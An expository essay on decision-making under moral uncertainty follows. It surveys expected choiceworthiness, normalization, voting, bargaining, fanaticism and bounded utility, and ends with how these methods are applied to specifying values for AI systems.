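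The choice between these readings can change what you ought to do, and neither theory determines which reading is right. Suppose you can give 3 units of welfare to a rich person or 2 to a poor one. You have a 40% credence in utilitarianism and a 60% credence in a prioritarianism that counts the poor person's benefits double. If a unit of welfare for the rich person has the same value on both theories, the options are worth 3 and 4 on prioritarianism, and MEC favors the poor person by 0.2. If a unit for the poor person has the same value on both, the options are worth 1.5 and 2 on prioritarianism, and MEC favors the rich person by 0.1.

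### A universal scale

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that all moral theories are about one quantity, choiceworthiness, and disagree only about how much of it each option has. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* traces the idea to MacAskill's 2014 analogy with electric charge. Physicists can choose any unit for charge, but the amounts of charge are real and do not depend on anyone's theory. Under Jennifer Rose Carr's 2020 proposal, which does not use theories, a person assigns credences directly to claims about how choiceworthy an option really is, then takes the average.

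Rival theories may not share a scale. An orthodox decision theorist may say that a theory's numbers only represent its ranking of risky prospects, so there is no further quantity on which theories could differ. Suppose a "loud" version of utilitarianism holds that everything matters a thousand times as much as it does on the ordinary version. Both versions rank the options in every choice the same way, so no argument about a case could favor one over the other. But to apply MEC, a person split between utilitarianism and Kantianism needs to know which version of utilitarianism she believes. Unlike electric charge, a moral theory's loudness has no effects that instruments can measure. Carr's proposal avoids the question of how theories compare, but a person still needs some basis for her credences about degrees of choiceworthiness, and it is hard to see where she would get one.

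### Giving each theory an equal say

Another approach is to accept that some theories cannot be compared and look for a fair way to decide anyway. Lockhart rescales the theories so that, in any given choice, the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each. Sepielli objected that one can be unfair to people but not to theories. If a choice is trivial according to a theory, it seems wrong to inflate the stakes. He also asked why we should equalize the gap between the best and worst options when we could as easily equalize the gap between the best option and the average.

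MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept much of this but think that giving theories an "equal say" is a sensible way to decide when there are no facts about how the theories compare. MacAskill and Ord, with Owen Cotton-Barratt, had proposed equalizing each theory's variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. Two arguments support this choice. The first is that a theory that scores all options alike has no influence on a decision, so a theory's influence can be measured by how far its scores are from uniform. The natural measure of that distance is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The second argument measures influence by how much a tiny increase in credence in a theory improves the decision by that theory's standards. Equalizing this also leads to equal variance.

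Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill use an extreme case to show why the range is a poor measure. Suppose someone has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and a 99% credence in a utilitarianism with upper and lower limits, each set at the fate of 10 billion people. Under the ban, every option is either permitted or forbidden, so equalizing ranges over all possible options makes any lie as bad as the worst possible option under the utilitarian theory. She must then tell the truth to a murderer who comes looking for her family.

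Equal variance has a weakness of its own, which a small example brings out. Suppose you have a 48% credence in T1 and a 52% credence in T2, and four options with these scores:

| Option | T1 (48%) | T2 (52%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The ranges are already equal, so Lockhart's rule gives A a score of 0.48 and B and C 0.52 each. Equalizing the variances means dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which is about 0.433 for T1 and 0.5 for T2. T1 gains influence because it favors only one option, while T2 favors two. Without D, both standard deviations are about 0.471, and T1 loses its advantage.

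| Method | A | B and C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.48 | 0.52 | B or C |
| Equal variance, all four options | 1.11 | 1.04 | A |
| Equal variance, without D | 1.02 | 1.10 | B or C |

D is at the bottom on both theories and nobody would choose it, yet including it determines whether A beats the others. The usual remedy is a measure, which gives the options weights that add up to 1. If someone describes one option as two, its weight is divided between them and the result stays the same. But using a measure does not settle how much weight D should get. If A, B and C share the remaining weight equally, A wins only if D has more than about 12% of the total.

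Weighting all conceivable options, instead of only the available ones, would stop the answer from changing when an option disappears. But nobody can survey every conceivable option, and there may be no principled way to weight them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore tentatively prefer to count only the available options. In their 2019 draft *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention that the problem can be partly remedied by leaving out any option that another option beats on one theory and at least equals on the rest. This removes D and so favors B or C, but adding an option that nothing beats in this way can still change the result.

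### Theories that only rank

All these methods assume that each theory provides a cardinal scale, which measures how much better one option is than another. Tarsney's 2021 paper on structural diversity challenges this assumption. The Ten Commandments forbid certain acts without specifying whether one is, for example, three times as bad as another. In everyday morality, some wrongs are worse than others, but it is seldom specified by how much. Some philosophers also believe that certain values cannot be compared at all, so their theories do not even provide a complete ranking.

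For ordinal theories, which only rank options, MacAskill proposed a voting method called the Borda rule. An option gets a point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it, and each theory's points are multiplied by your credence in it. Suppose you can do nothing, divert a trolley with a switch, or push a man in front of it. Utilitarianism, with 40% credence, ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. A simple Kantianism, with 30%, ranks doing nothing first and the other two equally. A more refined Kantianism, also with 30%, ranks doing nothing first, then the switch, then pushing. The switch wins with 50 points to 40 for doing nothing, although you are 60% confident that doing nothing is best. If the switch can go left or right and you count these as separate options, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50, so the Borda rule also needs a measure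 over the set of options.

It is also hard to combine ordinal and cardinal theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show a problem with the obvious procedure, which is to average the comparable cardinal theories and then put the resulting ranking to a vote with the ordinal ones. Suppose an ordinal theory with a credence of 4/9 ranks A above B above C. A cardinal theory with a credence of 2/9 scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and a comparable one with a credence of 3/9 reverses those scores. Their average, weighted by credence, favors C, and C wins the vote because the two theories have a combined credence of 5/9. Now suppose you lose all confidence in the cardinal theory that favored A and raise your other credences in proportion. The ordinal theory then has a credence of 4/7, so A wins, even though the theory you rejected favored A. To avoid this, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively treat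 Borda scores as if they were cardinal values and give them the same variance as the cardinal theories.

This can look like inventing information that the ordinal theories lack, an objection that *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* raises against assigning numbers by rank. That paper also contains an argument that truly ordinal theories may not deserve any credence. Take three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. A theory that only ranks them cannot represent the bombing as *much* worse than the smaller gift. Perhaps most theories that seem ordinal have rough magnitudes, which a range of values could represent. However, the wider the ranges, the fewer options a decision rule can exclude. For a purely ordinal theory, the rule may exclude only options that are no better than some alternative on any theory and worse on at least one.

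### Bargaining instead of averaging

The encyclopedia entry covers voting but not bargaining, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore. They treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and use a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. For each option *a*, take the amount by which it improves on the disagreement point *d*, the result if no deal is reached, according to each theory. Raise each gain to the power of one's credence in the theory, and choose the option with the highest product:

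Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Multiplying one theory's values by ten increases every option's product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same and no exchange rate between the theories is needed.

The results depend heavily on the disagreement point, though, which is what would happen if talks broke down. Theories do not negotiate, so there is no fact about what that would be. Suppose you have $100 to give and are evenly split between a theory on which only money for charity X matters and one on which only money for charity Y matters. If neither charity would get anything when talks broke down, the best deal gives each $50. If Y would get $40 and X nothing, the best deal gives X $30 and Y $70.

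Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's "Moral Marketplace" divides your resources among moral theories in proportion to your credence in each. You use each share as its theory recommends, unless another arrangement is better according to all the theories. Suppose a donor, Jane, has a 60% credence that deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens and a 40% credence in the reverse. If the two theories are on a common scale, MEC tells her to give everything to deworming, while the marketplace approach splits the money 60 to 40. If she is instead evenly split between funding fertility treatment and funding contraception, those gifts would cancel out, so both theories would favor buying malaria nets. The approach is also less demanding than MEC. Someone with a 10% credence in Singer's view may give a tenth of their money and keep the rest, provided the theory with the other 90% is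 indifferent between giving and keeping it.

But theories don't actually own anything, and the case for giving them shares rests largely on the intuition that donations should be divided this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that Nash's formula treats dividing the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it as equally good, since both have the same expected value on each theory. People who want to divide their donations would rarely be satisfied with the coin.

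The marketplace has more trouble when a choice cannot be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket, so that a 10% credence in pushing a man in front of a trolley means a 10% chance of pushing him. They disagree about this proposal, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose whichever option is most likely to win the lottery after any deals. But where the theories have nothing to trade, this amounts to MFO. When the credences are 51% and 49%, it recommends the same act that had an expected choiceworthiness of −48.49.

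Stakes can matter if the theories bargain over several choices at once. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund help for homeless people or work to prevent human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters much more. If she takes the choices separately, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction, because each theory then prevails on the choice that matters more according to it. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options are the plans she can decide on now, which include the combined plan. This gives a sensible answer for Jenny, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead a person can plan.

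Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. The published version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, is more favorable: bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

### Asking what one would want

Makins keeps the averaging formula but changes what goes into it. MEC uses the value that a theory assigns to an option. Makins instead uses how much the person would desire the option, all things considered, if she supposed that the theory were true:

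ED(A) = Σ d(A | Tᵢ) × P(Tᵢ)

Suppose you are wondering whether to tell a friend that he sings badly. You give some credence to an absolute ban on lying, which doesn't assign numerical values to your options. You can still imagine that the ban is correct and ask how strongly you would then want to tell the truth. Since all the values are strengths of your own desires, they are already on the same scale.

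Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires across different suppositions makes no sense, because a supposition is a standpoint from which one judges, not part of what one judges. Makins replies that people compare beliefs this way all the time. For example, one can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

This account concerns only instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to one's own ends. It therefore allows a person to care very little about morality, even when she supposes that a demanding theory is true. Makins accepts this and says that others may criticize her on moral grounds. A fully conscientious person, who wants her desires to match what is really at stake, is a harder case. She would have to compare the theories to decide how strongly to want one option if Kantianism is true, relative to another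 if utilitarianism is true, and the proposal was meant to avoid that comparison.

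## Fanaticism, and the use of these ideas in specifying AI values

Suppose you have a 99.9% credence in a moral theory on which 100 units of choiceworthiness are at stake in a choice, and a 0.1% credence in a rival theory that favors the opposite option and on which 1,000,000 units are at stake. The first theory contributes 0.999 × 100 = 99.9 units in favor of its option, and the second contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 in favor of the other. Under MEC, you should therefore do what you are almost certain is wrong. The same is true if your credence in the second theory is only one in a million but a billion units are at stake.

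The general thesis behind this result is fanaticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines for both goods and bads. It holds that for any sure good and any probability, however small, there is a finite good so large that a gamble with that probability of yielding it, and a morally neutral outcome otherwise, is better than the sure good. Likewise, for any sure bad and any such probability, there is a finite bad so large that the corresponding gamble is worse than the sure bad.

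People who are certain of their moral theory have this problem too. A utilitarian who counts total welfare can always imagine more people to help, so the possible stakes have no upper limit. For someone who gives enormous weight to a ban on killing, a tiny risk of killing can outweigh everything else. Risk-averse people can also be fanatical. On Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, a cautious person might square each probability before weighing it, so that one in a thousand counts as one in a million. A large enough prize at those odds would still beat a sure 100 units, but it would have to exceed 100 million units, compared with 100,000 under expected value.

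### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But any cutoff looks arbitrary, and the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose you ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and a dam has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing next year. That risk is well above the cutoff, but the chance that the dam fails on any particular day is only about one in 3.65 million, so if you list the days separately, you can ignore them all. The rule can also make you indifferent between two options that are identical except that one adds a tiny chance of saving a life.

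"Tail discounting" is a more careful version, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of an option's whole range of outcomes. It avoids the first problem by grouping all the dam failures together, but it is still open to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable and together guarantee a loss. Suppose you hold a ticket in a two-stage draw, with a one-in-2,000 chance of winning each stage, and the prize is a vaccine that will save a million people. Your overall chance is one in four million, so you count the ticket as worthless. A dealer offers you a contract under which you pay ten cents now and must sell him the ticket for $1,000 if you win the first stage. A one-in-2,000 chance of $1,000 is worth about 50 cents, so you agree. If you lose the first stage, you are down ten cents. If you win it, you have a one-in-2,000 chance of saving a million people, which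 you no longer ignore, so you pay a dollar to cancel the sale. Either way, you end up worse off than if you had refused the contract. You could avoid this loss by looking ahead, but Petra Kosonen's 2022 thesis contains further money pumps against tail discounting.

Small risks also add up. If an airline runs a million flights a year and ignores a one-in-two-million risk of a crash on each, it has about a 39% chance of a crash in one year and a 99% chance over ten. It could apply the cutoff to the combined risk of its whole schedule instead, but then someone has to decide how many flights, years or airlines count as one policy.

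### Limiting how much value can count

The other standard remedy is a bounded utility function, which earlier capped the value of saving lives so that it could never justify a killing that was certain to happen. Let the utility of saving *n* people be *n*/(*n* + 100). Saving 100 people then has a utility of 0.5, and the utility stays below 1 however many people are saved. A one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is therefore worth less than saving one person for sure.

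This makes sense for money, since a second million dollars does less for you than the first. It is harder to defend for lives, because a person's life doesn't matter less when others have already been rescued. The formula also gives strange results near its limit of 1. Saving 10,000 people has a utility of about 0.9901, so a chance *p* of saving them is worth 0.9901*p*, while a chance 0.99*p* of saving any larger number is worth less than 0.99*p*. Under this formula, you should refuse to give up one hundredth of your chance of success even to save eight billion people instead of 10,000.

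Bounding utility has worse implications for losses. If *n* deaths have a utility of −*n*/(*n* + 100), then a 99% chance of eight billion deaths is better than 10,000 certain deaths, because its expected utility is slightly above −0.99 and theirs is about −0.9901.

Replacing the 100 in the formula with a billion moves these oddities to much larger numbers. It also allows more fanaticism, since a one-in-a-million chance of a vast good can now outweigh almost a thousand sure rescues. Raising the limit makes trade-offs between large numbers more sensible but gives tiny probabilities more influence, and nothing about morality seems to determine where the limit should be.

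### An argument for fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is true. The encyclopedia entry gives a short argument for it, adapted from Kacper Kowalczyk. With 1,000 people, the choice looks like this:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | One person, chosen at random | All 1,000 people or nobody |
| Chance that anyone gains | 100% | 0.1% |
| Each person's chance of gaining | 0.1% | 0.1% |
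| Size of the gain | 1 | 1.01 |

Each person has the same chance of gaining under both options but would gain slightly more under option 2. The first premise, a weak form of the *ex ante* Pareto principle, is that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects, so option 2 is better than option 1. The second premise is that choosing the beneficiary at random doesn't change the value of the gain, so option 1 is as good as giving 1 unit to a particular person for sure. The third premise is transitivity, so option 2 is also better than that sure gain, even though it will almost certainly help nobody. With a million people, the chance of helping anyone would be one in a million.

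The Pareto premise is the one to attack. Someone who cares about ensuring that at least one person gets help would have to say that this can matter more than what is better for each person, judged by that person's own prospects. A believer in fair lotteries might instead reject the second premise and say that the random choice makes option 1 *better* than the sure gain, but this doesn't avoid the conclusion, because option 2 is even better than option 1.

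Even if all three premises are true, they establish only a weak form of fanaticism. For any improvement and any probability, there is *some* situation in which that chance of a greater improvement is better, but the situation changes with the probability. One example is a view that maximizes expected average welfare and limits how well or badly any one life can go. On this view, in a population of 1,000, a 0.1% chance of raising the average by 1.01 (an expected gain of 0.00101) is better than raising it by 0.001 for certain. In a larger population, one person's gain adds less to the average, so an even smaller chance of a large increase can be better. The view still isn't fanatical in the full sense, because average welfare has a ceiling.

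One can reach the stronger thesis by adding a premise about population. The premise is that whenever one outcome is better than another, adding enough good lives to the worse one could make it at least as good as the better one, and adding enough bad lives to the better one could make it at least as bad as the worse one. People who judge outcomes by average welfare reject this, since adding lives cannot raise the average above the ceiling.

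### Prospects better than any of their outcomes

The main argument against fanaticism is that it commits people to preferring some gambles to any result those gambles could have. In an example based on the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and a ticket saves 2 people if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 to the expected number of people saved, so the expected number is infinite, though every actual result is finite.

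Suppose you can have either of two such tickets, A and B, which depend on different coins. You take A and learn that it will save 1,024 people. If you maximize the expected number of people saved, you would now rather have B, even if switching meant that one more person died. The same is true whatever number you learn. So you are certain to end up with B minus one life, when you could have chosen B at the start and lost no one. You would also give something up to avoid finding out how A turned out.

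Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs derived these consequences in 2021. They are a serious problem for anyone who accepts fanaticism because she trusts expected utility theory. Under the sure thing principle, extended to infinitely many cases, if you would prefer to swap whatever you learned, you should prefer to swap before learning anything. The fanatic violates this extended principle. She can reply that the ordinary principle covers only finitely many cases and that nobody sells tickets with unlimited prizes. The case for fanaticism, by contrast, needs only a finite population at each step. But a theory of rational choice that works only when there are finitely many possibilities is a less secure guide than its defenders usually claim.

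### Can MEC escape?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that whatever solves fanaticism under empirical uncertainty will probably solve it under moral uncertainty too, so fanaticism is not a special objection to MEC. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this. A person can bound her own utility function, but MEC takes each theory's values as they are, and total utilitarianism's values have no limit. If she adds a bounded version of utilitarianism, the unbounded one still stays in the calculation unless her credence in it is zero.

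A better proposal is to pass first-order values through a bounded function that reflects caution about risk, and then average the results. Baker tries 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which stays close to *x* for small values and never goes above 100. If you have a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one, the fanatical theory can add at most 0.001 to the average.

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | MEC | With the bounded function |
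|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | about 10 | about 9.97 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 | about 5 |

The function restores the moderate answer, but it also hides real differences in stakes. If one theory with 49% credence has 100,000 at stake and another with 51% has 10,000, the function reduces both stakes to roughly 100 and the second theory wins. A person might also be unsure whether this kind of caution is right. She then has to choose between MEC and the cautious rule under uncertainty, and far more seems to be at stake in that choice according to MEC, so both the regress and the problem of fanaticism return.

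Baker also considers ruling out theories that we *know* to be false, even if we give them a little credence. We may know that a stranger who promises to create astronomical value in exchange for a wallet is lying. It is much harder to claim to know that there are no absolute moral bans, or that no "loud" version of an ordinary theory is true, because loud and quiet versions agree about every case.

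Infinite stakes make the problem worse, because an option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined if you have some credence that it is infinitely good and some that it is infinitely bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord concede that this, if left unsolved, "simply breaks MEC". More refined arithmetic for infinite numbers can restore an answer, but then the theories with infinite stakes alone determine it.

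Normalization does stop fanaticism, but Baker thinks its drawbacks outweigh this benefit. Someone might be evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and Dudeism, a joke religion inspired by *The Big Lebowski* that advises everyone to take it easy. Normalizing would give the two views equal influence, even though much more seems to be at stake on Singer's view. This objection is strongest against normalizing over only the available options. If one could normalize over all conceivable options, a theory could still have more influence in choices that are unusually important by its own standards. Even then, no theory could have more influence because morality as a whole would matter more if it were true.

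Baker concludes that MEC looks significantly less plausible than rivals without this problem, such as externalism and MFT. This comparison makes the rivals look better than they are. They avoid fanaticism about moral theories by ignoring how much is at stake according to the theories they set aside, which was also the complaint about normalization. They also don't prevent fanaticism about facts. Someone who follows MFT, and whose favorite theory is total utilitarianism with ordinary expected value, will still hand over the wallet in Pascal's mugging.

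### From one agent's doubt to a society's disagreement

Researchers who try to specify values for AI systems have adopted MEC and run into the same problems with it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave each moral theory its own reward function. When the rewards share a scale, a program can be trained to follow MEC by maximizing their sum, weighted by credence in each theory. When they don't, a theory measured in "micro-utils" gets a million times the weight it would have in "utils".

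Ecoffet and Lehman tested two remedies in simple simulated trolley problems. In the first, each theory has a fixed number of votes to use over a series of actions, but it can use as many on a trivial matter as on a grave one. The second scales the theories' values to have equal variance across the situations the program encounters as it acts. This settles which options to count, which is a problem for the philosophical version, but the exchange rate between theories then both depends on the program's behavior and helps determine it.

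They describe a theory's credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favors it, and suggest basing this number on the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. But these measure different things. A credence of 10% is one agent's uncertainty, which a good argument could remove. If 10% of the public hold a view, they may have a claim to influence even if the designer is sure they are wrong. And a survey in a slaveholding society might show overwhelming support for slavery, which would be poor evidence that slavery is permissible.

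The change of meaning also affects the arguments about MEC. Sepielli objected to "equal say" because one cannot be unfair to a theory, but that objection doesn't apply to the people who hold the theory. Giving weight to an unlikely theory with high stakes may be sensible caution for a single agent, but in a society it can mean that 1% of people dictate to everyone else.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024) worry about this kind of fanaticism in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. In their example, a firefighting robot can attend to only one of two burning rooms. A utilitarian theory with 99% support scores going left at −1 and going right at −2. A theory of duty with 1% support scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. MEC scores going left at −100.99 and going right at −11.98, so the robot goes right.

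Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at level *k* if, whatever theories one starts with, one can always add others with a combined credence of at most *k* that settle the ranking. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small. A trimmed average, which discards the highest and lowest scores up to a set share of credence at each end, is fanatical only above that share. Choosing the option with the highest median score is never fanatical, but it means that a theory with 51% credence always prevails, however much is at stake on the others. They lean towards moderate trimming, which brings back an arbitrary cutoff and the problem of how to count theories. If the rule trims up to 10% at each end, it keeps an extreme theory with 11% credence, but if that theory is split into two near-identical versions with 5.5% each, it discards one of them.

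In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) place the robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, gives the left room a score of 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere, has a credence of 0.4 and gives them scores of 4 and 3. Both theories favor the insulin, and so does MEC, with expected scores of 2.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right.

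Szabo and Modgil then adjust the credences separately for each room, because a small robot cannot reliably predict how long the blockade will last. They cut the weight of every score that depends on such predictions to a tenth, which leaves only the rule about saving the patient at full weight. They then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1.

| | Left room: score (weight) | Right room: score (weight) |
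|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 (0.6) | 0 (0.13) |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 (0.4) | 3 (0.87) |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot now saves the patient, although both theories favor the insulin. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which the overall ranking should place one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to selective departments.

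The comparison is not very convincing. Men and women applied to different mixes of departments, but a theory cannot be more likely to be true of one room than of the other. The robot doubts its forecast, which is a matter of fact. Suppose there is an even chance that the blockade will end and the insulin will be worth nothing. The left room's scores then fall to 0.5 and 2, and with the original credences plain MEC favors the patient by 1.2 to 1.1. The theories now rank the rooms differently, so there is no violation of Pareto to explain.

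### Choosing a target and a method for choosing it

If the numbers represent shares of people, it is natural to seek a compromise between those people. Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, argues that neither moral parliaments, which vote on behalf of different views, nor maximizing "socially expected choiceworthiness" reliably finds one. Both methods can miss a compromise even in a simple case. Suppose 60% of people value three policies at 10, 0 and 5.5, and the other 40% value them at 0, 10 and 5.5. A simple vote and a weighted average (6 to 5.5) both favor the first policy. Nash's bargaining formula favors the third, which is the compromise, if everyone would get 0 without a deal.

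Lloyd proposes bargaining as the basis for an alignment target, the standard that developers try to make an AI system conform to. Groups of people, unlike moral theories, have real alternatives to an agreement, so the disagreement point is less arbitrary. But a group that could build a powerful system by itself would have a better alternative than most, and so would get more from the deal. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favor a parliamentary approach instead.

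*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a researcher's blog post, stays closer to the original sense of moral uncertainty. It proposes that an AI system should hold a wide range of possible value systems and change their weights as little as new moral data allow. A constitution would protect the institutions that moral inquiry needs and guarantee existing beings a minimum level of welfare. Updating the weights this way does not prevent fanaticism if the system then maximizes expected choiceworthiness, but the guaranteed minimum would limit what the system could sacrifice for a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

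Developers still have to pick one of these methods, and Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that they face their own regress. Designers should avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree about moral decisions and how to make them, but people can also disagree about any method for settling the dispute. For example, holding a vote to choose between voting and bargaining already favors voting. Robinson finds the existing ways of stopping the regress either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and proposes a new strategy for designers. Tarsney's stopping point would be difficult to apply here, because a norm that binds each person's own reasoning doesn't give a company the authority to impose it on millions of people who reject it.
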